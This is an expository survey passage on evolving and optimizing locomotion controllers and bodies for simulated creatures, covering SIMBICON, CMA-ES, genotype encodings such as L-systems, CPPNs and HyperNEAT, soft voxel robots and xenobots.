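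One five-link creature, the bounder, had 240 connections, each with a whole-number weight from −2 to 2, which allows about 10¹⁶⁸ different networks. The program tried 200 at random and scored each by the distance the creature covered in six seconds. Typically, between 1 and 5 percent of the networks produced useful movement. Even at 1 percent, 200 tries have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. These figures suggest that random sampling alone can often find a useful network for a small creature.

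The program then made about 1,000 small trial changes to the best creatures, adjusting spring strengths, delays and sensor ranges. It did not change the weights, because a small change to a weight usually either had no effect or transformed the whole movement. One creature with two links and a single motor had five gaits, including the cartwheels its designers had hoped for.

When characters had six or more links, fewer of the random networks produced attractive motion, and van de Panne and Fiume thought it futile to expect the method to generate a human high jump. They also noticed that controllers picked for their performance on flat ground could cross hills, but fine-tuning them for speed made them less robust.

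In 1995 Radek Grzeszczuk and Demetri Terzopoulos optimized controllers for simulated marine animals with far more complex bodies. Controllers are easier to optimize in water because a swimmer has no ground to trip on, so its score changes smoothly as the parameters change. On land, a tiny parameter change can make a walker's foot land slightly late and trip it, which sharply lowers its score.

### A walker designed by hand

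People designed controllers for two-legged walking in three dimensions mostly by hand. *SIMBICON* (Yin, Loken and van de Panne, 2007), short for "simple biped control", has three parts that were reused in later optimized walkers.

The first part is a cycle of pose states, each with a target angle for every joint. A walk needs four states. In one, the right leg lifts and swings forward for a fixed time, and in the next it drives down until the foot lands. The other two mirror these for the left leg.

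Next come the joint springs. At each time step, every joint produces the torque

torque = k × (target angle − current angle) − c × (speed of rotation)

In the flat version of the character, *k* is 300 newton-metres per radian and *c* is 30. A knee that is 0.2 radians short of its target and turning toward it at 1 radian per second therefore gets 60 − 30 = 30 newton-metres. The joints rarely reach their targets. For instance, while the swing leg is coming down in front of the body, its target is behind the body, and the pull toward that target brings the foot to the ground.

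The last part keeps the character upright. The controller measures the angles of the torso and the swinging thigh against the vertical, not against neighboring parts, so a tilted torso does not misplace the foot. The hip of the standing leg has no target. It supplies whatever torque the torso and the other hip require, so no outside force has to hold the body up. The controller then corrects the target of the swinging hip continuously:

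target = default angle + c₁ × d + c₂ × v

*d* is the horizontal distance from the standing ankle forward to the center of mass, and *v* is the forward speed of the center of mass. If the default is 0.4 radians, both gains are 0.2, *d* is 0.1 metres and *v* is 1 metre per second, the target is 0.62 radians. If a push raises the speed to 1.5, the target becomes 0.72, and a leg 90 centimetres long lands about 7 centimetres farther forward, where it can catch the body. The distance term matters when the character steps on the spot. When its speed is momentarily zero, it may need to step forward or backward, and only *d* distinguishes the two cases.

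Yin and colleagues set their controllers' target angles and gains by hand, using sliders and a draggable stick figure, or took the angles from recordings of people. The three-dimensional walker stayed up after forward pushes of 340 newtons lasting 0.4 seconds. The hand-made walk looked like marching because its forward drive came from the hips, while people push off mainly with the ankles.

### A search that changes shape

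The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) let researchers tune controllers for animated characters automatically. Unlike a plain evolution strategy, it learns which directions to favor in its random variations.

In each round, the program draws a set of parameter lists from a bell-shaped cloud, simulates each one and ranks the results. The center of the next cloud is a weighted average of the better half, with the most weight on the best. The program then chooses the cloud's new shape by updating the covariance matrix, a table of numbers that records how widely each parameter varies and which parameters vary together.

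An invented controller has two parameters, stride length and step duration, in convenient units. The first cloud of samples is centered at (0, 0) and has the same spread in every direction. The three best samples are (1, 1), (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), so the new center, with equal weights, is (1, 1). If the new spread were measured from this new center, it would be about 0.23 units across the direction of progress and zero along it. The next samples would then all lie on a line at right angles to the direction in which the walker was improving, and the search would stall.

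CMA-ES measures the spread from the old center instead:

new covariance = average of (sample − old center)(sample − old center)ᵀ over the better samples

This gives a spread of about 1.4 units along the line of progress and 0.23 across it. The next cloud is a long ellipse, and most of its samples lengthen the stride and the step duration together. The full algorithm also adjusts the size of the cloud separately and blends in the shapes from earlier rounds, because a handful of samples gives a poor estimate of the shape.

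*Optimizing Walking Controllers* (Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann, 2009) used CMA-ES to make three-dimensional human figures walk without recorded motion. The controller was a modified SIMBICON with toes. *Locomotion Synthesis Methods for Humanoid Characters* (Wang, 2010) describes the search in detail, including its 184 open parameters, some of which set the starting posture. CMA-ES ran 19 simulations per round, whereas estimating the slope of the score by changing each parameter in turn would take at least 184. A thousand rounds on 19 processors took about three hours, roughly as long as one of Sims's runs.

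### What the score had to contain

Animation researchers call the fitness function an objective function and usually write it as a sum of penalties, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues gave most penalties a dead zone. A walker within 0.025 metres per second of its target speed receives no speed penalty, and beyond that the penalty is the square of the difference. Without the dead zone, the search can keep reducing a speed error too small to see and neglect reducing the walker's effort.

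Geijtenbeek, van de Panne and van der Stappen (2013), in *Flexible Muscle-Based Locomotion for Bipedal Creatures*, also used CMA-ES, for humans and imaginary two-legged animals moved entirely by simulated muscles. They used fewer penalties than Wang. Wang removed five of the terms from the human walker, one at a time.

| Term | Wang and colleagues | Geijtenbeek and colleagues | Wang's walker without it |
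|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Optional target speed | Target speed | |
| Effort | Sum of squared joint torques | Estimated metabolic energy | Jerky arms |
| Head stability | Steady speed, upright head | Steady speed and orientation | Jerky upper body |
| Falling | Very large penalty | Test stops, and the remaining time counts as a total miss of the target speed | |
| Feet | No stubbed toes, no push-off before the foot is flat | No sliding | Abrupt landings |
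| Twisting | Little change in the body's spin about the vertical | | Arms swing with the wrong legs |
| Division of effort | Hip, knee and ankle in the human ratio, 43:4:53 | | Half-crouched walk |

The twisting term improved the look of the walk and kept the walker upright longer. The walker with the term kept going for at least 100 seconds, while the one without it fell soon after the ten-second test. The other effects were judged by appearance, except for the half-crouch, in which the knee's share of the effort rose from 5 to 21 percent.

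Removing the effort penalty and rewarding speed produced extremely fast walking. With effort measured per unit of speed and no target speed, optimization produced a different pace for each body, including 1.79 metres per second for the tall figure. Wang also used this score to optimize the original SIMBICON body and controller. The result was slower than Wang's walker and used nearly three times as much effort, so the toes and the changes to the controller mattered as well as the score.

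When effort is penalized, optimization can produce a character that stands still. Wang avoided this by starting from a hand-tuned controller that could already take a few steps. Geijtenbeek and colleagues gave effort a small weight, so it had little influence until the creature could roughly hold its target speed.

### Muscles, pushes and slopes

A simulated motor can deliver its full torque at once, at any joint angle and speed. A muscle cannot. Its active force is

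force = activation × maximum force × length factor × speed factor

A muscle with a maximum force of 2,000 newtons pulls with only 540 newtons when it is half activated, slightly away from its best length (a factor of 0.9) and shortening quickly (a factor of 0.6). Activation also takes time to build up, and Geijtenbeek and colleagues delayed every sensor signal by 5 to 20 milliseconds to imitate the delay in nerves. The user marks only rough regions where each muscle may attach, and the search finds the exact attachment points, muscle strengths and control parameters. This is useful for creatures that have no anatomy to copy.

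Changing only the target speed changed the gait. Human figures ran at higher speeds, and some creatures with bird-like legs began to hop, although no term in the score described either gait. When Geijtenbeek and colleagues removed the muscle properties and nerve delays and replaced the metabolic measure of effort with a simpler one, the creatures moved stiffly, with abrupt, strong torques. The comparison combined these changes, so it does not show how much each contributed. *Optimizing Locomotion Controllers Using Biologically-Based Actuators and Objectives* had already combined muscles with a metabolic energy cost for human figures, and found that this made their gaits measurably more realistic.

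However, the natural gaits were not robust. Some of Wang's first walkers fell when pushed less than half as hard as SIMBICON could withstand. *Optimizing Walking Controllers for Uncertain Inputs and Environments*, a follow-up by Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann, added random disturbances to the simulation and scored each controller on its average over ten runs. All candidates faced the same ten sets of disturbances, so none could score better by drawing an easier set.

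A controller trained without pushes could withstand at most 125 newtons from behind, while one trained with 400-newton pushes from all directions could withstand 425. But the second controller walked with its upper body bent almost parallel to the ground and used more than five times as much effort. On a beam half a metre wide, random pushes of only 30 newtons shortened the steps from 82 to 53 centimetres and brought the feet closer to the middle. This caution came from the disturbances and the penalty for falling off, as the score did not directly reward careful walking.

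Wang trained a controller on 100-newton pushes, then used it as the starting point for 200, and so on up to 400. Starting with severe disturbances easily trapped the search in poor local optima. The same approach worked on slopes. A walker trained on level ground fell on a 3-degree slope, but training a series of walkers, each starting from the one before, produced one that climbed a 12-degree slope and leaned into the hill. Researchers call this a continuation method, in which each search starts from the solution to a slightly easier version of the problem.

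van de Panne and Lamouret (1995), in *Guided Optimization for Balanced Locomotion*, had applied a similar idea to balance. They compared their guiding forces to the hand that steadies a baby learning to walk, and used them so that creatures could learn in steps. Continuation is a form of incremental evolution, but it asks less of the designer than most, because the route is a single number to turn up, such as the steepness of a hill or the strength of a push.

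### The price in prior knowledge

People built a great deal of knowledge about walking into these walkers: the cycle of four states, the left-right symmetry, the balance rule, a first controller that nearly worked and, in Wang's score, a ratio measured in humans for sharing effort among the joints. That ratio puts part of the score close to copying a recording on Nelson and colleagues' scale.

Some of the natural features are therefore less surprising than they look. Wang's walkers push off with the ankle, but the hand-tuned starting controller already did so, and the score rewarded it. The arm swing is a better candidate for emergence. In the search that used the original SIMBICON controller, nothing linked the arms to the legs, yet the arms came to swing opposite the legs. The score rewarded low effort and little twisting, among other things, but had no term for the arms.

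In 2007 Yin and colleagues doubted that reinforcement learning was ready to take over this work, because they thought it struggled with complex bodies, needed rewards that were hard to design and produced controllers that animators could not easily adjust. Neural-network policies trained with reinforcement learning have since replaced hand-written pose states, switching rules and balance formulas in much of the field. Heess and colleagues' 2017 runners were an early example. Designing the reward is still hard, and some rewards, like the trot timetable in *SHOES*, prescribe a gait much as SIMBICON's pose states did.

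## Direct and developmental encodings

Wang's walker had 184 open parameters, and each one set a single property of the controller or the starting posture. A list like this is a direct encoding, in which every part of the phenotype has its own entry in the genotype. An indirect encoding (also called "generative" or "developmental") holds rules for growing or repeating parts, so one entry can affect many of them. Sims's body graph is indirect, because a single Leg node can produce twelve boxes.

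The mapping from genotype to phenotype matters because selection can only choose among the creatures that mutation and crossover produce. Even if two encodings can describe the same bodies, mutating a given parent will produce different offspring under each. A creature that is one mutation away from a better gait under one encoding can be stuck at a local optimum under the other.

### Lengthening six legs

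A direct encoding of a six-legged body with three trunk boxes and two boxes in each leg might store three dimensions for each of the 15 boxes. That makes 45 numbers, 12 of which are leg lengths, so lengthening all the legs takes 12 mutations. If each mutation raises or lowers one of the 45 numbers at random, the chance that 12 mutations in a row lengthen every leg box once is about 1 in 600 trillion. Selection can preserve partial progress, but only if each step helps, and a creature with one long leg and five short ones probably limps. In an indirect encoding where all the legs share one description, a single mutation can lengthen them all.

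Lengthening only the front left leg is easier with the direct encoding, which takes two mutations. The indirect encoding takes at least three: one to copy the leg description, one to make the front left leg use the copy, and one to change the copy. The first two mutations don't change the body, so selection does not favor them.

Indirect encodings should do best where a good solution is regular. Clune, Stanley and colleagues (2011), in *On the Performance of Indirect Encoding Across the Continuum of Regularity*, define regularity as how much a structure's description can be compressed, usually because of symmetry and repetition. They point out that about 25,000 genes specify the trillions of cells in a human body.

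### Grammars that rewrite strings

The biologist Aristid Lindenmayer devised L-systems in 1968 to describe how plants and other simple organisms grow. An L-system is a set of rules for replacing symbols in a string. In each round the program replaces every symbol that has a rule, all at once, and after the last round it reads the string as building instructions. Here is an invented one for the six-legged body:

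T(n) → S {+L} {−L} T(n−1), if n is more than 0

T(0) → nothing

L → J F F

S adds a trunk box, J a joint and F a leg box. The signs + and − turn to the left and right, and after building what is inside a pair of braces, the program returns to where it was before them. Starting from T(3), the string grows as follows:

Round 1: S{+L}{−L} T(2)

Round 2: S{+JFF}{−JFF} S{+L}{−L} T(1)

Round 3: S{+JFF}{−JFF} S{+JFF}{−JFF} S{+L}{−L} T(0)

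Round 4: S{+JFF}{−JFF} S{+JFF}{−JFF} S{+JFF}{−JFF}

Changing the leg rule to L → J F F F adds a box to each of the six legs, and starting from T(4) adds a trunk segment with its own pair of legs. Sims's graph works similarly, and *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994) notes the relation to L-systems.

Hornby and Pollack (2001), in *Evolving L-Systems To Generate Virtual Creatures*, used L-systems to evolve creatures with hundreds of parts, whereas earlier systems had not exceeded 50. They also judged the results to look more natural. With Hod Lipson, they then compared the method with an encoding that could not reuse parts. In *Generative Representations for the Automated Design of Modular Physical Robots*, the three report that changes to genotypes that could reuse parts moved through the space of designs more effectively than changes of the same size to genotypes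 that could not. They also built some of the evolved robots, which had many more components than earlier machines whose bodies and controllers had evolved together.

### Networks that paint a pattern

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes the coordinates of a point and returns what belongs there, such as the color of a pixel, a type of robot module, or the material of one block in a soft body. Each node applies a simple function, such as a sine or a bell curve. A bell curve makes a pattern symmetrical because it has the same value at equal distances on either side of its center, and a sine makes a pattern repeat. Cells in an embryo detect their position from chemical gradients, but a CPPN receives the coordinates directly.

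HyperNEAT uses a CPPN to set the weights of a controller. The designer assigns each neuron coordinates in space. For each connection, the CPPN takes the coordinates of the two connected neurons and returns the weight.

Suppose a four-legged creature has one sensor and one motor per leg. The left legs are at x = −1 and the right legs at x = 1, with the rear legs at y = −1 and the front legs at y = 1. A very small CPPN with one wave-shaped node could compute

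weight = 2 · cos( π/2 · [(x₁ − x₂) + (y₁ − y₂)] )

where the sensor is at (x₁, y₁) and the motor at (x₂, y₂). From the left front sensor to the right rear motor, the differences are −2 and 2. They add up to 0, so the weight is 2. From the same sensor to the right front motor they are −2 and 0, and the weight is −2. The first column of the table gives all 16 weights of this network. The other two columns show what happens if mutations cut the y coordinates or the x coordinates out of the formula.

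| The motor is on | x and y | x only | y only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor's own leg | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The leg across from it | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| The other leg on the same side | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| The diagonally opposite leg | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The first set of weights tends to make diagonal legs move together, as in a trot. With x only, the legs on each side tend to move together, as in a pace. With y only, the two front legs tend to move together, as do the two rear legs, as in a bound. Under a direct encoding, getting from the first column to the second means reversing the signs of eight separate weights, and many of the intermediate steps would favor no particular gait.

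Real controllers are much larger. One with three layers of 20 neurons, each layer fully connected to the next, has 800 weights. HyperNEAT starts with small CPPNs, and mutations gradually add nodes and links to them. The number of weights in the controller can grow without the genotype growing.

The designer chooses the layout of the neurons, and Clune and colleagues found that this choice can bias which regularities evolve. The trot in the example was easy to express because the legs were at the corners of a square.

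### Bodies that grow from one unit

Bongard and Pfeifer, in *Evolving Complete Agents using Artificial Ontogeny*, grew each creature from a single sphere by simulating genes that switch one another on and off. The genotype starts as a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 1. Any value below 0.1 marks the start of a gene, so a random genotype has about ten. The next seven numbers specify which chemical controls the gene and over what range of concentrations, which chemical the gene makes, how much, and where in the sphere. Of the 24 chemicals, two promote and suppress growth, 17 alter the neurons and their connections, and five only control other genes.

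When a sphere grows to twice its original radius, it splits into two spheres of the original size, joined by a hinge. The two spheres have the same genes but different concentrations of chemicals, so genes that are active in one may be inactive in the other.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, has one gene and ignores the spread of chemicals within a sphere. The first sphere starts with chemical M at a level of 0.9, and the level of every chemical falls by 0.005 per time step. While M is above 0.2, the gene raises the level of a growth chemical by 0.008 per step, for a net gain of 0.003. As long as any growth chemical remains, the sphere's radius increases each step by 1 percent of its original size.

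- At step 100 the sphere has doubled in radius and holds 0.3 of the growth chemical. It splits, and the new sphere gets half of the growth chemical but no M. Its copy of the gene therefore stays off, and it stops growing after 30 more steps.
- At step 140, M in the first sphere falls to 0.2 and the gene switches off, with the growth chemical at 0.27.
- At step 194 the growth chemical runs out. The first sphere has reached 1.94 times its original radius, just short of a second split.

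The result is a creature with two spheres of different sizes. If a mutation lowers the gene's threshold from 0.2 to 0.17, the gene stays on until step 146, the growth chemical lasts until step 203, and the first sphere splits again at step 200, giving the creature three parts.

Bongard and Pfeifer compared successive record-holders in ten runs and found that mutations acting early in growth had more variable effects on the body than those acting late. They argued that evolution therefore always has both large and small changes available, which might help it escape local optima. They did not test this by comparing their encoding with another.

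The creatures had to travel toward a target. Their score depended on the position of their rearmost sphere, so growing toward the target did not raise it. The best creatures from different runs looked alike, with a long body and a few outgrowths at the back for stability. In most runs, evolution hardly changed the sensor and motor that the program places in every new sphere, so the designers had supplied much of the controller.

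Growth can also make the search unreliable. Bongard (2002), in *Evolving Modular Genetic Regulatory Networks*, ran a later version 60 times, with 300 creatures and 300 generations each. Only two runs produced large creatures that walked with several powered joints. In some others, small creatures of no more than six units moved forward, and in several, nothing walked. To keep creatures from scoring by falling over, Bongard counted only the distance covered in the second half of the test, but some evolved to fall over just after the halfway point.

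### Comparisons on regular and irregular problems

The simulator Framsticks, whose creatures have bodies made of sticks, supports several encodings, so it is convenient for comparing them. Komosinski and Rotaru-Varga (2001), in *Comparison of different genotype encodings for simulated 3D agents*, tested a direct encoding and two higher-level ones, one recurrent and one developmental. They evolved creatures for height with muscles working, height without them, and speed. The direct encoding gave lower scores than the other two, which reached similar scores with different-looking creatures.

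An encoding's advantage may come only early in the search. In *Evolution and Morphogenesis of Simulated Modular Robots*, Veenstra, Faina and colleagues evolved locomotion in robots with at most 5, 10 or 20 modules. The generative encoding produced good robots sooner than the direct encoding at all three size limits, but with more generations the difference was no longer statistically significant.

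These comparisons change more than one thing at a time, because each encoding has its own kinds of mutation and crossover. Clune and colleagues used a stricter control called FT-NEAT, which keeps HyperNEAT's selection, crossover and number of neurons but evolves each weight of the controller separately instead of computing the weights with a CPPN. In 2009 Clune and others had tested both methods on a simulated four-legged robot. HyperNEAT far outperformed FT-NEAT, largely because its mutations affected all the legs together and so kept them coordinated.

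A four-legged robot on flat ground is a very regular problem, however. To see what happens on others, the 2011 study varied the regularity of three problems. In the simplest, evolution had to reproduce a target network. Every weight lies between −3 and 3, so the largest possible error is 6, and the score is

sum over all weights of (6 − |evolved weight − target weight|)

The target weights can be completely patterned, random or anything in between. When they are random, a direct encoding can still correct one weight at a time, but a change to a CPPN shifts many weights at once and usually spoils some while improving others. In the robot problem, the researchers lowered the regularity by giving some joints a constant error, so that the same command no longer moved all the legs in the same way.

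HyperNEAT's advantage over the direct encoding grew with the regularity of the problem, and its performance dropped on irregular problems. *How a Generative Encoding Fares as Problem-Regularity Decreases* (Clune, Ofria and Pennock, 2008) had earlier reported that this advantage shrank as regularity fell, until the direct encoding performed better.

The obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of encoding. *HybrID* uses HyperNEAT to find the overall pattern of weights, then copies them into a direct encoding that adjusts them one by one. It beat HyperNEAT in most conditions, by as much as 40 percent. The experimenter had to choose when to switch, so Helms and Clune's *Improving HybrID* tested switching automatically when progress stalls, and also evolving a CPPN together with a separate correction for each weight. Each alternative beat the original HybrID on some problems.

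### Four attempts on one robot

Researchers have used QuadraTot, a 3D-printed robot with four legs, in a series of gait experiments. In 2011 Jason Yosinski and colleagues evolved HyperNEAT controllers directly on the robot, and the best gait was nearly nine times as fast as one designed by hand. In *Learning Fast Quadruped Robot Gaits with the RL PoWER Spline Parameterization* (2012), Shen, Yosinski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adjust smooth curves of joint angles on the physical robot. The resulting gait was about 16 percent faster than HyperNEAT's. Another group also beat HyperNEAT, evolving gaits in simulation with a simpler encoding tuned by hand to produce regular movement.

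Lee, Yosinski and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding*, suspected that HyperNEAT had lost to a simpler encoding because it was evolving gaits on hardware, where every test is slow and noisy. They evolved its gaits in simulation and then moved them to the robot, where they were the fastest yet for that machine. So the ranking depended on where the search took place as well as on the encoding. The simpler encoding's results are not evidence for direct encodings either, because its designers had put the regularity in by hand.

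Indirect encodings have the clearest advantage for bodies with many similar parts, for controllers with hundreds of weights that have to coordinate similar legs, and for searches that stop early. The advantage is less clear for a robot with only a few modules and plenty of search time, and it disappears when the best solution has little pattern to exploit.

### Copying a given body

Moulin, Pasero and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Morphological Encoding for Evolutionary Robotics in ARIEL*, compared four encodings of robots built from a core, hinges and blocks: a direct encoding that lists the modules as a tree, an L-system, a CPPN, and NDE, in which a fixed random network turns three lists of numbers into a body. The main task was to copy a complex target robot, and each encoding had ten runs of 200 generations with 100 robots per generation. In a separate task, each robot's score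 was how much it differed from the ten robots most like it.

| Encoding | Copying error, counted in edits to the body | Copying error, from six body measurements | Difference from similar robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree (direct) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 1.99 |
| CPPN | 0.25 | 0.34 | 2.27 |
| NDE | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| L-system | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1.71 |

The direct encoding copied the target bodies best by both measures, and the CPPN produced the most varied bodies. The tree's variety score averaged 1.99 but differed widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.37. When the target changed during a run from complex bodies to simpler ones, the tree recovered after each change, while the CPPN never adapted. The L-system was still improving slowly when the copying runs ended.

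Moulin and colleagues also ran evolution with every robot's fitness set to zero, so that only the encoding and its mutations shaped the population. The CPPN populations drifted toward symmetrical bodies, and the L-system populations toward balanced numbers of joints and limbs. NDE had the weakest bias. A bias toward symmetry doesn't help evolution copy one particular body, but it might well help when the body has to walk.

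The experiment could not test that, because the robots had no controllers and did not move. Moulin and colleagues left locomotion for later work. Medvet and co-authors (2023) had already compared a direct and an indirect encoding for soft robots that learned to move by reinforcement learning, in tasks such as crawling through a cave. Bodies evolved under the direct encoding became better at learning, mainly by learning faster, but those evolved under the indirect encoding did not always improve.

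## Soft creatures made of voxels

The soft robots that Medvet and co-authors evolved are grids of small deformable blocks, or voxels, with no joints. They move because some of the blocks swell and shrink. Unlike Sims's creatures, which can bend only where two rigid boxes meet, a voxel creature can bend anywhere, so its gait depends heavily on how its materials are arranged.

### Masses, springs and swelling

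Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution Gym*, simulate flat soft robots in two dimensions. Each voxel is a square with a point mass at every corner, four springs along its edges and two along its diagonals. Neighboring voxels share the masses and the spring on their common side. A spring pulls its two ends together, or pushes them apart if the result is negative, with

force = k × (current length − rest length)

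where *k* is its stiffness. Passive voxels come in a rigid type with stiff springs and a soft type with weaker ones. In an active voxel, the controller sets the rest length along one axis to between 0.6 and 1.6 times its normal value, and the springs then push or pull the corners toward the new length. The controller sends commands 50 times a second, with 30 simulation steps between commands. The rest length moves toward its target gradually, which favors smooth movements over abrupt ones.

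VoxCAD, the simulator that Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, describe, works in three dimensions. Each voxel is a single mass that can also rotate, and the beams that join it to its neighbors resist stretching, bending, shearing and twisting. Where two materials with stiffnesses E₁ and E₂ meet, the beam has a stiffness of

2E₁E₂ / (E₁ + E₂)

If one material is 100 times as stiff as the other, the beam between them is only 1.98 times as stiff as the softer one. A bone-like patch therefore deforms at its edges rather than in the middle.

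Hiller and Lipson checked the simulator against textbook results for a thin beam. The simulated beam sagged 0.822 millimetres, compared with 0.823 in theory, and its first six vibration frequencies were within about 10 percent of the theoretical values. Stiff materials take more computing time because the longest stable time step is inversely proportional to the square root of the stiffness. Time steps that were too long for the body later allowed the vibrating robots to evolve.

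### How two voxels creep

Two active voxels side by side, each 10 millimetres long, touch the ground at a rear, a middle and a front corner. If all the point masses are equal, each of these corners carries a third of the weight. Suppose each can resist 0.01 newtons before it slips. Two corners together then resist 0.02 newtons, so when one corner has to move relative to the other two, it slides and they hold. In this invented example, the front voxel swells slightly before the rear one:

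| Event | Rear voxel | Front voxel | Rear corner | Middle corner | Front corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 mm | 10 mm | 0 mm | 10 mm | 20 mm |
| Front voxel swells | 10 mm | 12 mm | 0 mm | 10 mm | 22 mm |
| Rear voxel swells while front voxel shrinks | 12 mm | 10 mm | 0 mm | 12 mm | 22 mm |
| Rear voxel shrinks | 10 mm | 10 mm | 2 mm | 12 mm | 22 mm |

The creature has moved 2 millimetres, and ten cycles take it one body length. The swelling travels from front to rear while the body moves forward. If the rear voxel swells first, the creature creeps backward.

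The creature needs the delay between the voxels to move forward. If both swell in unison, the two ends slide apart and then back. If one swells exactly as the other shrinks, only the middle corner moves, back and forth. Larger creatures can travel without the delay by bouncing or rocking, so that a foot carries little weight while it moves forward and a lot while it pushes.

### Four materials and six gaits

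Cheney and colleagues evolved creatures in VoxCAD on a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 voxels. The creatures were built from four materials. Two were active, swelling and shrinking by 20 percent in opposite phases, and two were passive, one soft and one stiff. The creatures had no controller apart from this fixed cycle, so the placement of the materials determined the gait. Each run evolved a population of 30 creatures for 1,000 generations.

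Some runs used a pattern-producing network to lay out the body, and others used a direct encoding that stored 5,000 separate values. The runs with networks produced much faster robots, while those with the direct encoding barely improved on their random starting bodies. The networks tended to produce large patches of one material, which swelled together like a muscle. Under the direct encoding, neighboring voxels often worked against each other. But the two encodings also used different genetic algorithms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

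With one active material, the robots could only hop or bounce, and they soon stopped improving. Adding soft passive material made them significantly faster, and so did adding the second active material. The stiff material made no significant difference, although a few robots used it like bone in their legs and galloped.

The researchers also tried penalties on the number of voxels, on the connections between them and on active material. The penalty on active material significantly reduced the distance covered, though not by much, and the robots evolved to contain more passive tissue. Cheney and colleagues sorted most of the winners into six gaits:

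- The L-Walker is a block bent into an L that pivots at the bend.
- The Incher arches its back to bring its hind leg forward, then flattens out.
- The Push-Pull shoves with a large hind leg and pulls with its front.
- The Jitter bounces its back end up and down.
- The Jumper springs upright and tips forward as it falls.
- The Wings sweeps two arms down and outward.

The last three never evolved without a penalty. None of the penalties describes a way of moving, but they changed which gaits appeared.

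### Stiffness on land and in water

Corucci, Cheney and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving soft locomotion in aquatic and terrestrial environments*, varied the stiffness of the material across five levels from 0.001 to 10 megapascals, roughly from jelly to firm rubber. They ran evolution 15 times at each level, on land and in water. Selection favored creatures that traveled far, had few active voxels and had few voxels overall, with a separate score for each. Evolution also set the frequency of the swelling and a separate delay for each voxel.

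On land, stiffer robots were faster, up to a stiffness of 1 megapascal. The softest robots collapsed and scored only by sprawling. At 0.01 megapascals they crawled and inched, at 0.1 they bounced and ran, and from 1 upward many walked upright on legs. Corucci and colleagues estimated that a body deforms under its own weight by about 15 percent at 0.1 megapascals but only 1.5 percent at 1 megapascal, which is little enough for legs to hold it up.

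In water the order was reversed, and the softest robots were the fastest. However, those of intermediate stiffness went farthest per unit of active material. Many had passive fins or tentacles that the active voxels swung through the water. The active voxels swelled and shrank equally fast, so they could not produce thrust by pushing fast and returning slowly, which would have worked because the drag on each face grew with the square of its speed. Soft fins probably helped because they bend with a delay and so have a different shape on the push than on the return. The fluid model left out vortices and the inertia of the water, so the robots could not swim like fish or squid.

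Corucci and colleagues also repeated Sims's watersnake experiment with the comparison it had lacked. Some populations spent 4,500 generations in water and then 4,500 on land, others did the reverse, and control groups stayed in one place for all 9,000. Starting on land made the robots significantly worse swimmers. Starting in water seemed to help walkers, but the difference in distance was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected starting in water to help because almost any flapping moves a creature there, while a weak random creature on land may not overcome friction. They tested the transitions at only one material stiffness, 0.1 megapascals.

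Some of the robots that moved ashore kept their old parts for new uses. In two lineages, swimming tentacles shortened into legs.

### Bodies that evolve and controllers that learn

A robot that moves in a fixed rhythm can't respond to a staircase or a falling box. In Evolution Gym, a genetic algorithm evolves the bodies, most of which fit in a 5 × 5 grid, and PPO trains a new neural network to control each one. The network's inputs are the positions of the voxel corners and, on rough ground, the height of the terrain nearby. Training takes 512,000 steps per body, or about 1,000 runs of 500 steps, whereas Cheney's robots needed no training.

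The 32 tasks include walking, climbing, carrying, throwing and changing shape. Bhatia and colleagues compared three ways of searching for body designs on ten of these tasks. A simple genetic algorithm, which gives each voxel a 10 percent chance of changing, did best overall. Pattern-producing networks did well at locomotion but poorly at handling objects, perhaps because a gripper needs an irregular shape. This fits the earlier finding that indirect encodings do best on regular problems.

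None of the methods solved the hardest tasks:

- In Beam Slider, a robot has to slide a beam along a row of pegs from below. Only one moved it across several pegs.
- In PlatformJumper, the best robot landed on many platforms and then got stuck in a gap.
- In Hurdler, the best robot cleared many thin obstacles and then caught on a wide one.

Later work has made progress on other tasks. In *Evolving Embodied Intelligence*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the controller with a network that treats the body as a graph of connected points, so a mutated child can inherit most of its parent's trained network even if it has gained or lost voxels. On a throwing task, their best robots scored 6.1 and 6.3, against about 3.3 for two methods with ordinary networks. The new controllers also quickly came close to the best possible score on two tasks that Bhatia and colleagues had rated hard, placing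 a box on a table and catching a spinning box. The study did not include Beam Slider, PlatformJumper or Hurdler.

The 2021 genetic algorithm is still a standard baseline. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) uses it as the main comparison on seven tasks for a method that carries its search from 5 × 5 bodies to 10 × 10 ones. *EvoGymCM* (2026) makes material stiffness part of the design, whereas earlier work on the platform fixed it.

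In *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Alican Mertan and Nick Cheney trained a controller for each of the 1,305,840 viable bodies in a 3 × 3 grid. Neither the number of active voxels nor their share of the body determined how well a robot moved, and robots with the same amount of active material performed very differently depending on where it was. They also found that evolution often stalls on bodies one mutation away from better ones.

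### Designs built from frog cells

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) evolved voxel creatures and then built one of the designs from living cells. Passive voxels represented skin, and active ones represented heart muscle, which contracts on its own. The creations are better known as xenobots, a name that *Biological Robots* connects with the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, which supplied the cells.

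The first designs evolved on simulated land with finely tuned muscle timing. They bounded along, entirely off the ground 47 percent of the time, which the real tissue could not do. Kriegman and colleagues then simulated buoyancy and drag, and gave each muscle voxel a random delay that evolution could not adjust. The new designs touched the ground 93 percent of the time.

The team ran evolution 100 times, selecting for distance covered in ten seconds, and put the best design from each run through two filters. The robustness filter scrambled the muscle delays and ranked the designs by how well they still moved. The build filter removed shapes the team could not make, such as those with gaps narrower than 100 micrometres, which tend to close as the tissue contracts. It also removed designs that were more than half muscle.

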